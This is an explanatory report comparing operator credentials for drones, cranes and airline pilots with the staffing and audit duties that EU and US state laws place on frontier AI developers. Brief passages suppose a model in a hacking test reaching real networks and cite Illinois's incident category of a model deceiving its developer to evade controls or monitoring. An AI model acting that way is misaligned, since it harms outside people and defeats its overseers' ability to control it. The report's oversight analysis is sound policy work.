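Supporters of Part 108 want to replace case-by-case permissions with standing rules. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* argues that this could transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection, agriculture and deliveries. Individual certification also suits the work poorly, because someone supervising several automated drones rarely steers any of them, and a piloting exam would miss much of the job. The company chooses the software, the number of drones each person watches and the length of their shifts. It can therefore fix most of the likely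 problems, which is a reason to make it responsible for staff competence.

Flexibility is another advantage. In FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*, Pete Meachum, the Transportation Department's chief of staff, says officials did not want rules that would tie them to technology that soon goes out of date. He was talking about equipment, but a national examination could become outdated too.

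However, drone companies would have the same incentive as reactor owners to pass their own staff, and those that build the aircraft they fly would also control what the course leaves out, as a vendor does. Staff would have no credential to take to another employer. They would also have less protection if they refused an unsafe flight, because their status would depend entirely on the company, whereas a certificated pilot can say that the flight would put their own licence at risk.

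The proposed right-of-way rules make staff competence more important. In some areas, crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position electronically would have to give way to drones. A private pilot could then depend on a drone company's equipment, and on its staff if the equipment failed, with no way to judge either. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

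Company training makes sense for this work, but dropping every outside test is harder to justify. The FAA could let companies write their own courses and still send examiners to test a sample of coordinators on simulated failures, visiting more often when the drones are heavier or the areas are crowded. That would cost much less than certifying everyone and would show whether companies were passing people too easily.

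The rule is not yet final. The White House office that reviews regulations has had the final draft since 10 July 2026, and the law requires the FAA to publish the rule by 7 December. The agency has missed an earlier deadline set by a presidential order, which DLA Piper gives as 2 April and FedScoop as 1 February.

The public sent in nearly 3,100 comments on the proposal, more than half of them about right of way, according to Huber's *Part 108* (2025). AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reports that when the FAA reopened comments in January 2026, it asked only about right of way and electronic devices that make aircraft visible to one another, not about the staffing rules. Meachum has said that the final rule will be very close to what the public has already seen, so companies will probably get most of the control over staff qualifications that the FAA proposed.

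## Do mandated credentials make operations safer, and at what cost?

Dropping individual certificates for drone staff would be easier to defend if certificates did little to prevent accidents. There is less research on this than one might expect, even for cranes and airliners, whose accidents governments record in detail. People also often confuse three claims: that certified operators have fewer accidents, that certification is the reason, and that making certification compulsory prevents more accidents than the requirements employers and clients would have set anyway.

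A contractor that pays for certification may also train its crews well and maintain its cranes. Its certified operators would then have a good safety record even if the examination taught them nothing and excluded nobody. Even if certification does improve operators, nine in ten might already hold it because insurers and large clients insist on it. A law requiring it would then affect only the remaining tenth. These could include the worst operators, so the law might still be worthwhile, but its effect would be hard to see in national figures.

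### Why the evidence is thin

The National Wireless Safety Alliance, which certifies technicians who work on telecommunications towers, reported in 2021 that incidents involving the crew were about a third as likely on sites where its certified technicians were present. The National Safety Council's August 2026 report, *Certification in Crane Operations*, repeats this figure but advises caution because it does not come from academic research. Technicians were not assigned to sites at random, and companies that send certified people may also have better equipment and supervisors, so the figure does not show that certification made the sites safer.

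Comparing accidents before and after a new law avoids some of this problem, but governments usually change several things at once. OSHA's 2010 crane rule, for example, also tightened requirements for ground conditions, assembly, inspections and work near power lines. Certification did not become compulsory until November 2018, so a fall in deaths soon after 2010 could be due more to the rest of the rule.

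Fatal accidents are also too rare to reveal modest improvements. Cranes have killed about 17 people a year in American construction since 2010, and chance alone could easily move a year's count to 13 or 21. A requirement that prevented one death in ten would save fewer than two lives a year, and detecting this in the figures could take decades.

### Crane deaths before and after the federal rule

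The most thorough of the crane studies, by the National Safety Council, used federal records of workplace deaths from 1997 to 2024. Crane deaths in construction averaged 36 a year up to 2010 and 17.4 afterwards. The rate per 100,000 workers fell from 0.53 to 0.26. A simple comparison of the two periods suggests that the rule was very effective.

The council then ran an interrupted time series analysis, which estimates the existing trend and tests whether the figures depart from it when a rule changes. Deaths had already been falling by about 4% a year. The council found no statistically significant change in 2010, when the rule came in, or in 2018, when OSHA finalised it. A steady fall of 4% a year compounds to more than 40% over the 13 or 14 years between the midpoints of the two periods, so the existing trend could account for most of the drop.

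As the council points out, this does not show that certification has no effect. NCCCO, now CCO, launched the first nationally accredited crane certification in 1996, and many operators got certified long before federal law required it. Certification may have contributed to the downward trend, along with better training and technology. The analysis is more relevant to whether requiring certification added anything, but it is weak evidence even for that, because federal statisticians withheld the figures for 2019 and 2022. That left only four years of data after the 2018 deadline, two of them during the pandemic.

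In *Impact analysis of the new OSHA cranes and derricks regulations*, Cho, Boafo and colleagues (2017) compared accidents from 2002 to 2010 with those in 2011 and 2012. They found no significant link between the rule change and the number of accidents, although some types of accident became less common. This is weak evidence about the effect of compulsory certification, because the federal deadline was still years away in 2012 and because construction had slumped after the 2008 recession.

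Figures from Ontario and California, which the National Safety Council also summarises, look more favourable to certification. The Construction Safety Association of Ontario (2007) reported that crane deaths fell by nearly 81% after the province introduced compulsory training and licensing. The province standardised these from 1979 and required them of all new operators by 1982. In California, deaths fell by 80% and injuries by 57% in the three years after certification became compulsory, according to the *Cal-OSHA Reporter* (2008).

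The only figures for Ontario and California are before-and-after ones, with no comparison to places that kept their rules unchanged. Ontario's operators got more training as well as a licence, and cranes had also changed by 2002, when the data end, so the effect of the licence alone is unclear. Over a period as short as California's three years, a cluster of accidents just before the law could account for much of the fall. Governments often legislate after an unusually bad period, and accident numbers then tend to return to normal regardless of the law.

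Reviews that pool many studies have not settled whether mandated credentials make operations safer. Dyreborg and colleagues (2022), in a systematic review that the council cites, found little evidence that certification alone reduces injury rates. One reason is that accident investigators often fail to record whether the people involved were certified. Without that information, researchers cannot establish whether certified operators have fewer accidents.

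### The certifier's interest in the crane report

The NCCCO Foundation funded the crane report, according to the National Safety Council's accompanying press release, *NSC, NCCCO Foundation Release Report on Role of Certification in Crane Safety* (2026). OSHA says the crane certifier formed this foundation in 2018 to conduct research and advocate for safety and certification, among other purposes. The council deserves credit for publishing a result its funder probably did not hope for, but the press release omits the finding that deaths did not change distinctly after the 2010 rule. The analysis also does not support the title of a trade article in EHS Today, *Certification Improves Crane Safety*.

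The press release instead emphasises a survey in which more than 90% of respondents said that certified personnel make sites safer. The council sent the survey to about 42,500 people on the certifier's mailing list, advertised it elsewhere, and analysed 376 responses. Most respondents were operators, and 78% held a mobile crane certification. They know the work well, but they were judging a credential that helps their own careers. Only 68% of those who had worked in the industry before November 2018 said that compulsory certification had made sites safer.

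Among operators, 74% said certification had made them more confident in spotting hazards and 73% in reading load charts, but only 61% in handling loads. Respondents generally rated certified signalpersons, who direct the crane operator by hand or radio, above uncertified ones. The exception was non-standard signals, where only 37% thought certified people were better and 20% thought they were worse. This fits the operating engineers' complaint that the crane test covers only basic operation. Confidence is a poor measure of competence, but the pattern suggests that examinations teach standard knowledge better than judgement.

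### The 1,500-hour rule for airline pilots

On 12 February 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop stalled on approach to Buffalo, New York, and crashed into a house, killing everyone on board and one person on the ground. In 2010 Congress responded by requiring airline first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did. This certificate normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, but military-trained pilots and graduates of aviation degree programmes can qualify for a restricted version with fewer hours.

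The hours requirement did not fit the accident very well. Both Colgan pilots had more than 1,500 hours by the night of the crash; the captain had 3,379 and the first officer 2,244. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the first officer had fewer than 1,500 when the airline hired her in January 2008, so the rule would have delayed her hiring. But investigators concluded that the probable cause was the captain's response to the stall warning.

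The FAA's *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the regulation that carried out the law, estimated the effects of hours and training separately. The agency put the cost of requiring the certificate for first officers at $6.4 billion, or $2.2 billion in present value, and listed "No Identifiable Accident Benefits" as its benefit. Allowing credit for military and academic training cut the undiscounted cost by $2.3 billion. The FAA also added a training course and required first officers to hold a type rating. It expected these additions to cost $313 million and produce $577 million in safety benefits.

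To estimate those benefits, the FAA reviewed accidents from 2001 to 2010. It judged that the new standards could have prevented 31 airline accidents and 27 on commuter and charter flights, which together killed 99 people. This forecast comes from the agency that wrote the rule, and accidents look more preventable in hindsight. But the FAA could point to lessons, such as how to recover from a stall or fly in icing, that might have helped particular crews. It is harder to say which accidents another 500 hours would have prevented. The American Action Forum, a think tank, quotes the FAA's accident investigation office as finding little relationship between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

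Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues, in *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents*, reached a similar conclusion from 50 major airline accidents between 1991 and 2010. Only two of the first officers had fewer than 1,500 flight hours. Investigators did not cite pilot performance as a cause of either accident, but they did in 34 of the other 48. Boss and colleagues report this difference as statistically significant, but the test they used is unreliable for a group of two. Even if first officers' hours made no difference, there would be about a one in ten chance that investigators cited pilot performance in neither accident.

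A bigger problem is that nobody knows how many first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours were flying at the time. Boss and colleagues think there were probably very few, in which case even two accidents might be a high rate. A result that seems to favour the law has the same problem. First officers without the airline transport pilot certificate were involved in 3 of the 31 accidents between 1991 and 2000, but 9 of the 19 between 2001 and 2010. They may have been less safe than certificated first officers, or airlines may have been employing more of them.

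Other research suggests that experience does protect pilots. Li and colleagues (2003) followed 3,306 commuter and air-taxi pilots, who also need government certificates, for ten years. The pilots had 66 crashes in 12.9 million hours of flying, and those with more flight time at the start of the study were significantly less likely to crash. Li and colleagues could compare crashes with hours flown, which Boss and colleagues could not. But the pilots were 45 to 54 years old when the study began, so it provides little evidence about whether a young first officer becomes safer on reaching 1,500 hours.

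New airline pilots with 1,500 flight hours or fewer have tended to need less extra recurrent training than those with more. Since the law took effect, pilots with fewer than 1,500 hours have generally needed military training or an aviation degree to get hired, so the difference partly reflects how they learned to fly and does not show that inexperience helps.

The strongest claim for the rule comes from the Air Line Pilots Association, a union whose members benefit when pilots are scarce. ALPA (2026) says that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the new regulation, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. This is another before-and-after comparison, and its period begins three years before first officers had to comply and ends just before two accidents in 2025. Crashes are so rare that the loss of one full airliner can greatly change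 a decade's fatality rate. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the 1,500 hours from that of the new training course. The FAA expected only the training and type-rating requirements to bring measurable safety benefits.

### When licensing helps, and whom it helps

Economists have studied similar questions across many occupations. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland considered markets where customers cannot judge quality. Customers will pay only for average work, so the best practitioners, who have higher costs, leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard can stop this by keeping out the worst practitioners. But Leland warned that a profession allowed to set its own standard would tend to set it too high.

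Carl Shapiro argued in *Investment, Moral Hazard, and Occupational Licensing* (1986) that compulsory training makes good work easier for practitioners to provide, so they are more likely to provide it even when customers cannot check. Customers who care a lot about quality gain from this, but those who would have accepted a less trained person for less money lose that option.

Milton Friedman, in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), thought that licensing mainly benefited the people who already held licences, because they usually control the requirements and can raise their own incomes by keeping others out. He objected less to certification, because customers remain free to hire someone without it. Morris Kleiner and Alan Krueger estimated in 2013 that licensing was associated with about 18% higher pay, while government certification that left others free to do the work had a much smaller effect.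 Some of the gap may reflect differences between the people who get licences and those who do not.

A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that most of the research did not show better quality or safety from stricter licensing, while most studies that examined prices found higher prices. These findings are a serious reason not to assume that a licence improves the work, but they apply less directly to cranes and airliners, because much of the research concerns services such as dentistry, where the customer chooses the practitioner and bears most of the harm. According to the National Safety Council, only 29% of the people killed in American crane accidents between 2015 and 2024 were crane or tower operators. Milton Friedman, a critic of licensing, accepted that harm to third parties was the best argument for it.

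Employers can judge an operator better than most patients can judge a dentist, because they can watch the operator work and check references. The case for compulsory certification therefore depends less on employers' ignorance than on their willingness to accept risks to other people.

Scarcity may have a safety benefit that most of this literature leaves out. The Air Current, an aviation news site, sees little evidence linking flight hours to accidents but suggests that the 1,500-hour rule may have helped indirectly by giving pilots more power to push back. Pilots who are hard to replace may find it easier to refuse an unsafe flight. If so, the restriction on entry that Friedman criticised is part of how the credential improves safety. It would be an expensive way to protect people who speak up, though, and legal protection against dismissal could provide some of the same benefit without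 reducing the supply of pilots.

### What the crane rule costs employers

OSHA estimated in 2018 that its revised crane rule would affect employers of about 117,130 operators. The new requirements would cost these employers $1,637,000 a year, or about $14 per operator. Evaluating operators would account for $1,481,000 of this, documenting the evaluations for $62,000 and extra training for $94,000. US agencies typically value preventing a death at around $10 million, so the requirements would pay for themselves if they prevented one death every six years.

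The figure is low because most employers already evaluated their operators, and it covers only what the 2018 revision added. It excludes the fees, preparation and lost working time for initial certification, so it does not measure the full cost of compulsory certification.

A badly designed credential can be expensive. OSHA dropped the capacity requirement because it judged it useless for safety, and estimated that this saved a one-time $25,678,000, because a very large number of operators no longer needed an additional certification, plus $426,000 a year. The one-time saving alone would pay for more than 15 years of the new evaluation, documentation and training requirements.

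### What a lenient examiner does

Whether a credential is worth its cost depends heavily on how well the examination separates competent people from the rest. In an invented example, 140 competent and 60 incompetent people apply for certification. A strict examiner passes 90% of the competent candidates and 20% of the others. A lenient examiner also passes 90% of the competent candidates, but 50% of the others.

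| | Strict examiner | Lenient examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Competent candidates who pass | 126 | 126 |
| Candidates who pass without being competent | 12 | 30 |
| Total who pass | 138 | 156 |
| Share of certified operators who are not competent | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| Competent candidates who fail | 14 | 14 |

Without any examination, 30% of the operators would not be competent. The strict examiner reduces this to 8.7%, but the lenient one only to 19.2%. An employer could not tell from a certificate which examiner had issued it.

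Both examiners also fail 14 competent people, who lose work while their employers lose good operators. Raising the pass mark would fail more of the 12 who should not have passed, but probably more of the competent people too. Respondents to the National Safety Council's survey described this problem in practice, saying that some experienced operators do well on site but struggle in formal tests.

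A regulator cannot tell from the pass rate alone whether an examiner is strict or lenient. The strict examiner passes 69% of these candidates and the lenient one 78%, but the strict examiner could also pass 78% of a better group. If 166 of the 200 candidates were competent, the strict examiner would pass about 156, of whom only about 7 would not be competent. For the same reason, the high pass rates of reactor operators are weak evidence of how demanding their examination is. Comparing pass rates is more useful when a certification body assigns candidates to examiners at random, because the candidates then no longer explain a difference in pass rates.

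A regulator could learn more by having independent examiners retest a random sample of certified operators without knowing their original scores. Among 100 certified operators, a perfect retest would find about 9 who were not competent if the original examiner was strict and about 19 if the examiner was lenient. A retest with the same error rates as the strict examination would fail about 16 of the strict examiner's operators and 23 or 24 of the lenient examiner's. Because this gap is smaller, the regulator would need a larger sample to be confident of the difference.

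It could also send experienced operators to take the test and make mistakes agreed in advance, such as skipping an inspection or misreading a load chart. If they passed, either the examiner or the scoring rules would be too lenient. This would test the examiner directly but would not show whether the examination covered the mistakes that matter most at work.

To check whether an examination measures the ability to operate safely, the regulator would need accident and near-miss records that include each person's certification status, which the National Safety Council recommends collecting. It would also need examination scores and a measure of how much each person had worked, since someone who operates a crane every day has more chances to have an accident. People who failed would still be missing from the records, because the law keeps them from operating unsupervised, but the regulator could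 compare people who barely passed with those who passed easily. If both groups had similar records doing similar work, the examination would probably be measuring something other than the ability to operate safely.

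## Who operates frontier AI systems, and what does the law require of them?

Frontier AI systems, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models and the products built on them, have no single operator comparable to the person at the controls of a crane. Engineers, managers and customers start, change and stop these systems at different stages, and some of these people work for companies that had no part in building the model. Anyone who wants to require a credential first has to decide which of them should hold it.

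### Six jobs

Developers divide the work differently, so the table is organized by what people do rather than by job title. One person at a small company may do several of these jobs. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, such as writing and running code, without a person approving each one.

| Job | Can start | Can change | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a training run | The run, or a restart from a saved copy | The data, the settings and the tasks the model learns from | The run |
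| Building and supervising test environments | A test | The model's tools, permissions and network access | The test |
| Monitoring agents | An alert or investigation | Alert rules, and sometimes an agent's permissions | Individual agents, if the company allows it |
| Deciding on release | Access for customers or the company's own staff | Who gets access, and on what conditions | A launch, or access after it |
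| Responding to incidents | The emergency procedure | Passwords, permissions and network connections | The affected agents, or a whole service |
| Overseeing a deployed system at a customer | A task or an automated process | The instructions and data the system receives | The customer's own use of the system |

During a training run, engineers give the model data or tasks, and software adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its outputs) based on the results. The engineers watch for hardware faults and for signs that the model is learning something they did not intend. Their mistakes may stay hidden for months, because a model can develop a fault in training that appears only when customers use it.

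Mistakes in testing can do harm much sooner. An engineer might test a model's hacking ability by having it attack a simulated company network. If the engineer leaves a route open to the real internet, the model could attack people who never agreed to take part. They would be at risk from someone else's mistake, like a passer-by under a crane's load, so testing may be the closest of the six jobs to those that governments already examine people for.

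Nobody can read everything that a large number of agents do, so the people who monitor them depend on software that flags suspicious actions. They need to know what that software tends to miss. They also need the authority to cut off an agent immediately, even on a night shift, without waking a manager first. An examination would not show whether a company gives its monitors that authority.

The people who read a model's test results and decide whether to release it may never operate it themselves. At a nuclear plant they would be managers, and an operator's licence would not cover them, even though management was the underlying problem at the Peach Bottom plant.

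Incident responders take over after something has gone wrong, often without knowing how far the problem has spread. They may have to shut down a service that paying customers rely on, so the company needs to decide in advance whether they can do this without approval.

The person who oversees an AI system for a customer has the narrowest control over it. For example, a recruiter who reviews a system's ranking of job applicants can reject the ranking or stop using the system, but cannot alter the model or stop anyone else from using it. European law regulates this oversight role in the most detail.

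### AI literacy in the European Union

The EU's AI Act uses "operator" for companies, including those that supply AI systems and those that use them. Most duties concerning staff fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-personal purposes. If a bank buys an AI system to assess loan applications, the seller is normally the provider and the bank is the deployer.

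Article 4 covers the widest group of people. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff and others who operated AI systems for them had a sufficient level of AI literacy. In July 2026, a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus weakened this duty. Providers and deployers now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must still consider what their staff already know, the setting in which the system will be used, and the people it will be used on. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) compares the old and new wording.

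The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, explains in its preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and particularly burdened smaller ones. This reasoning is fair for a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails and much less persuasive for a company that trains frontier models, but the same softer duty applies to both. A developer that gives its staff a sensible course probably complies, even if some of them learn little from it.

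Article 4 does not require a certificate or treat one as proof of compliance, though employers may respond to it by buying some of the certificates now on the market. The European Commission must publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board must adopt recommendations with common objectives.

### Overseeing a high-risk system

The Act sets stricter duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some systems used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under Article 14, the provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the design must enable the people who oversee it to:

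- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

This list would be a reasonable starting point for a job-task analysis. But Article 14 is mainly about design, and a provider can build a clear display and a working stop button without the operator ever learning to use them.

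Article 26(2) of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. The article does not define "necessary", name a qualification or require anyone to test the overseer. Deployers may also organise their own staff as they choose. Article 26 does not require a European hospital to evaluate a doctor who oversees a high-risk AI system, whereas an American employer must evaluate a crane operator.

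The requirement for authority matters because most operator credentials show what a person knows or can do, which is little help if a manager overrules them. If a bank tells a loan officer to follow the system's recommendation every time, or gives her forty seconds for each application, it may be in breach however well it has trained her.

Deployers must also monitor their systems. If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use of the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

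Overseers learn about a system's faults largely from its provider, just as surgeons depended on Intuitive to tell them about its robot. To address this, Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions for use to describe the system's limitations, any known or foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, and the measures for human oversight. A comparable duty would have made it harder for Boeing to justify leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual. But the provider still writes the instructions, so a deployer may not discover an omission until something goes wrong.

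The strictest rule on overseers concerns systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU countries can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where they consider this requirement disproportionate. The system must log who confirmed each match, so an investigator could trace the people behind a wrongful identification. But the Act does not specify how those people must prove their competence.

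A regulator could easily check a training record, but couldn't tell from it whether the oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers empirical evaluations of how effective oversight is in high-risk uses. For a hiring system, an evaluator could slip wrongly ranked applications into a recruiter's normal work and count how many the recruiter corrects. This would test working conditions as well as competence, because even a good recruiter would miss errors if given too little time.

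The duties on high-risk systems do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the Omnibus moved the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* describes the text as it stood in May 2026, which set the dates at 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for systems covered by EU product-safety law. Until then, Article 4 is the only one of these competence duties that companies must meet.

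### Training and testing fall mostly outside the AI Act

The Act has much less effect on the people who train and test frontier models. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market or goes into service. Most training runs and pre-release tests therefore fall outside the Act, so it does not regulate the competence of the people who run them.

This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. If engineers planned a simulated test but it reached real computers by mistake and affected other people, a court would have to decide whether the exclusion still applied.

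It is also unclear how far the Act covers a developer's use of its own models. A system counts as put into service when its developer first uses it in the EU for its intended purpose. A developer whose Paris office uses an unreleased model to write software might therefore have to take some AI literacy measures for those staff, although it could argue that it was still testing the model. The high-risk duties would not normally apply, since writing software is not in itself a high-risk use.

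The high-risk duties also do not apply to a general-purpose model as such, because the Act has separate rules for those models. If a recruitment company turns a general chatbot into a system for screening applicants, it becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to design the human oversight. The chatbot's developer normally has to cooperate, which can include explaining known limitations and failure modes. The developer does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. The recruitment company would then have to design the oversight without any right under this provision to information from the developer, which knows the model best.

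### American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law regulating frontier AI developers. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, these laws apply to any developer whose models users in those states can access, which effectively means every major developer in the world.

California's SB 53 came first and was a model for the Illinois law. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The California and New York laws both make large developers describe how they use third parties, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, but neither requires an independent audit.

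Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026, and its duties are the most demanding of the three. The act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those whose annual revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

From 1 January 2028, Illinois requires large developers to publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe how the company reviews risks before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, how it responds to critical safety incidents, and how it addresses the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. Illinois therefore regulates some of the internal work that the AI Act leaves out, but it lets the company decide who does this work and what they need to know.

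A company could use its framework to set a binding requirement for its own staff. If the framework allowed only engineers who had passed an internal test to launch agents with internet access, the company would have to follow that rule, and its auditor would check whether it had. The framework must also explain how the company incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body published a respected standard for operator competence, developers would probably have to explain how they were responding to it, even without a new law.

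Following the reporting rules takes considerable expertise. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours of having enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. One kind of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit such deception. Someone at the company has to distinguish this from an ordinary malfunction quickly, perhaps on incomplete evidence, but the reporting provisions set no qualification for that person.

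The Act defines one group of staff, "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The definition matters for whistleblowing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, update employees monthly on the concerns they have raised, and send summaries to officers and directors every quarter. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

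The Illinois rules give safety staff some of the protection that a licence gives a pilot who refuses an unsafe flight, without requiring them to hold a credential. Monitors and incident responders probably count as covered employees. An engineer on a training run might not if the company has made another team formally responsible for risk, even though that engineer could be the first to notice a problem.

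### The competence of auditors

Illinois sets more specific requirements for a developer's auditors than for its staff. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

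The audit report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has designated and empowered senior people to implement them. It also lists everyone who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. The signature makes the lead auditor personally answerable for the findings, but the audit provisions do not require the lead auditor to hold a licence or certification.

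This resembles the audited employer programme for crane operators, but the sanction is weaker. The Illinois auditor describes any material departures from the law and recommends improvements, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit provisions do not require the developer to stop work in the meantime. Publicity alone may make a company fix an embarrassing problem, but a developer can redact trade secrets and security details, and the most serious findings may well involve both.

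California will approve auditors but does not require anyone to hire them. SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the agency to consider whether an applicant has staff with "sufficient technical expertise" and is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending an organisation's designation. This is close to accreditation by a state agency.

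The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the scheme as voluntary. A developer's main legal reason to take part is that if someone sues over harm from its AI system, an audit against one of the state's standards is relevant evidence, though it does not settle the case. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

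SB 813 defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership, academic institution, nonprofit or corporation, so California could in principle designate an individual who works alone. That person would hold something close to a personal credential for assessing other people's systems rather than operating one.

Congress could go further. A bipartisan discussion draft, the "Great American AI Act", would have the federal government license the organisations that audit large frontier developers (DLA Piper, 2026). A federal licence would set a minimum standard for all auditors and reduce the risk that developers shop around for a lenient one. Illinois could accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own if the federal reporting and audit requirements were substantially equivalent or stricter.

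### Registering the company

From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The developer must renew the statement every year. It covers such things as the company's name, its offices and, if it is privately held, anyone who owns 5% or more. The filing resembles a licence because it is a condition of doing the work, but none of this information shows whether the people who run the model are competent.

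No one at a frontier developer has to hold a personal licence or certification under the competence duties in the AI Act, the Illinois rules on frameworks, audits and incidents, or California's SB 813. Other jurisdictions may have their own rules. A government customer could also require one by contract, much as the US Department of Defense already requires qualifications for computer security work.

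The proposed Part 108 would bring longer drone flights in the United States closer to this arrangement, although the FAA would still have to authorise the drone company. A large AI developer in Illinois will have to register and, from 2028, pay an auditor to check whether the developer follows the framework it wrote.

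## Which credentials exist for people who work with AI, and who checks them?

The competence duties in the EU AI Act and in the Illinois and California laws don't require anyone to hold a certificate in AI, but many organisations issue them. Most of these credentials are for people who use AI products or install them for customers. Frontier developers also vet outsiders before letting them use a model's most dangerous abilities. This vetting is more like a licence, because someone who fails it can't do certain work with that model.

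### Certificates from AI developers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs a scheme that resembles conventional professional certification. Anthropic's *Four role-based certifications for the people who put Claude to work* describes one exam on everyday use of Claude, one on building applications with it, and two on designing larger systems, including ones in which Claude works as an agent. Pearson, a testing company, supervises the exams and checks each candidate's identity. According to Udemy, which sells online courses, each exam lasts about two hours and the pass mark is 720 out of 1,000.

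Supervision makes it harder to send a substitute or look up the answers, but it doesn't show that 720 is the right pass mark or that the questions match the job. Anthropic says experts, including its own staff, designed the exams to reflect real work. An accreditor would ask for the job-task analysis behind that claim, but Anthropic names no accreditor. Pearson delivers the exams and issues the digital badges, which is different from accrediting them.

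Only people at firms in Anthropic's partner network can take the exams. These firms, many of them consultancies, install Claude for customers, and their rank in the network depends partly on how many certified staff they have. The top rank requires 1,000 certified staff, 100 customers and 15 public endorsements. More than 36,000 consultants earned a certification in the scheme's first months, and Accenture has committed to having 50,000 certified staff. Partner firms therefore have a reason to want an easy exam, and Anthropic has a reason to want many certified consultants, since they bring it business. The exam could still be strict, but Anthropic didn't say in its announcement how many candidates failed.

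*Claude Certified Architect*, an undated FAQ from Anthropic, tells candidates for one of the exams to complete the company's intermediate courses first. The draft of ISO/IEC 17024 bars a certification body from requiring its own course where an equivalent exists. freeCodeCamp, a free coding school, has published a preparation course for the same exam, so an accreditor would probably ask why candidates can't learn the material elsewhere.

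OpenAI has aimed at a much wider public, announcing in December 2025 that it wanted to certify 10 million Americans by 2030 (OpenAI, 2025). The first course taught workers to use AI tools. It ran inside ChatGPT, which served as tutor, practice space and source of feedback. To help keep standards high, OpenAI enlisted the course platform Coursera, the large American testing organisation ETS and Pearson's badge service, Credly. ETS knows how to build a reliable test, but it can't act as an independent check on a test it helps to produce.

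OpenAI is more careful in describing the free courses in its online academy, stating that its badges and certificates of completion "are not certifications". Learners earn a badge by scoring at least 80% on an assessment. The separate OpenAI Certified app, open by invitation to some companies and universities, includes role-play assessments that can return a score and feedback written by AI. If OpenAI sought accreditation for such a test, the new provisions of ISO/IEC 17024 on certification bodies' own use of AI would be relevant.

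### A vendor that certifies safety managers

Protex AI sells software that checks security footage from factories and warehouses for unsafe events. In May 2026, it launched the "AI-Ready EHS Leader Certification" (Protex AI, 2026) for managers responsible for environment, health and safety (EHS). The free online course has four modules covering how the technology identifies hazards, how to prevent injuries, how to protect workers' privacy, and how to introduce the software at work.

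Managers who complete the course receive the designation, which Protex AI says certifies their ability to lead safety-technology projects. The announcement mentions no exam, expiry date or outside accreditor. As described, the credential is a certificate of training.

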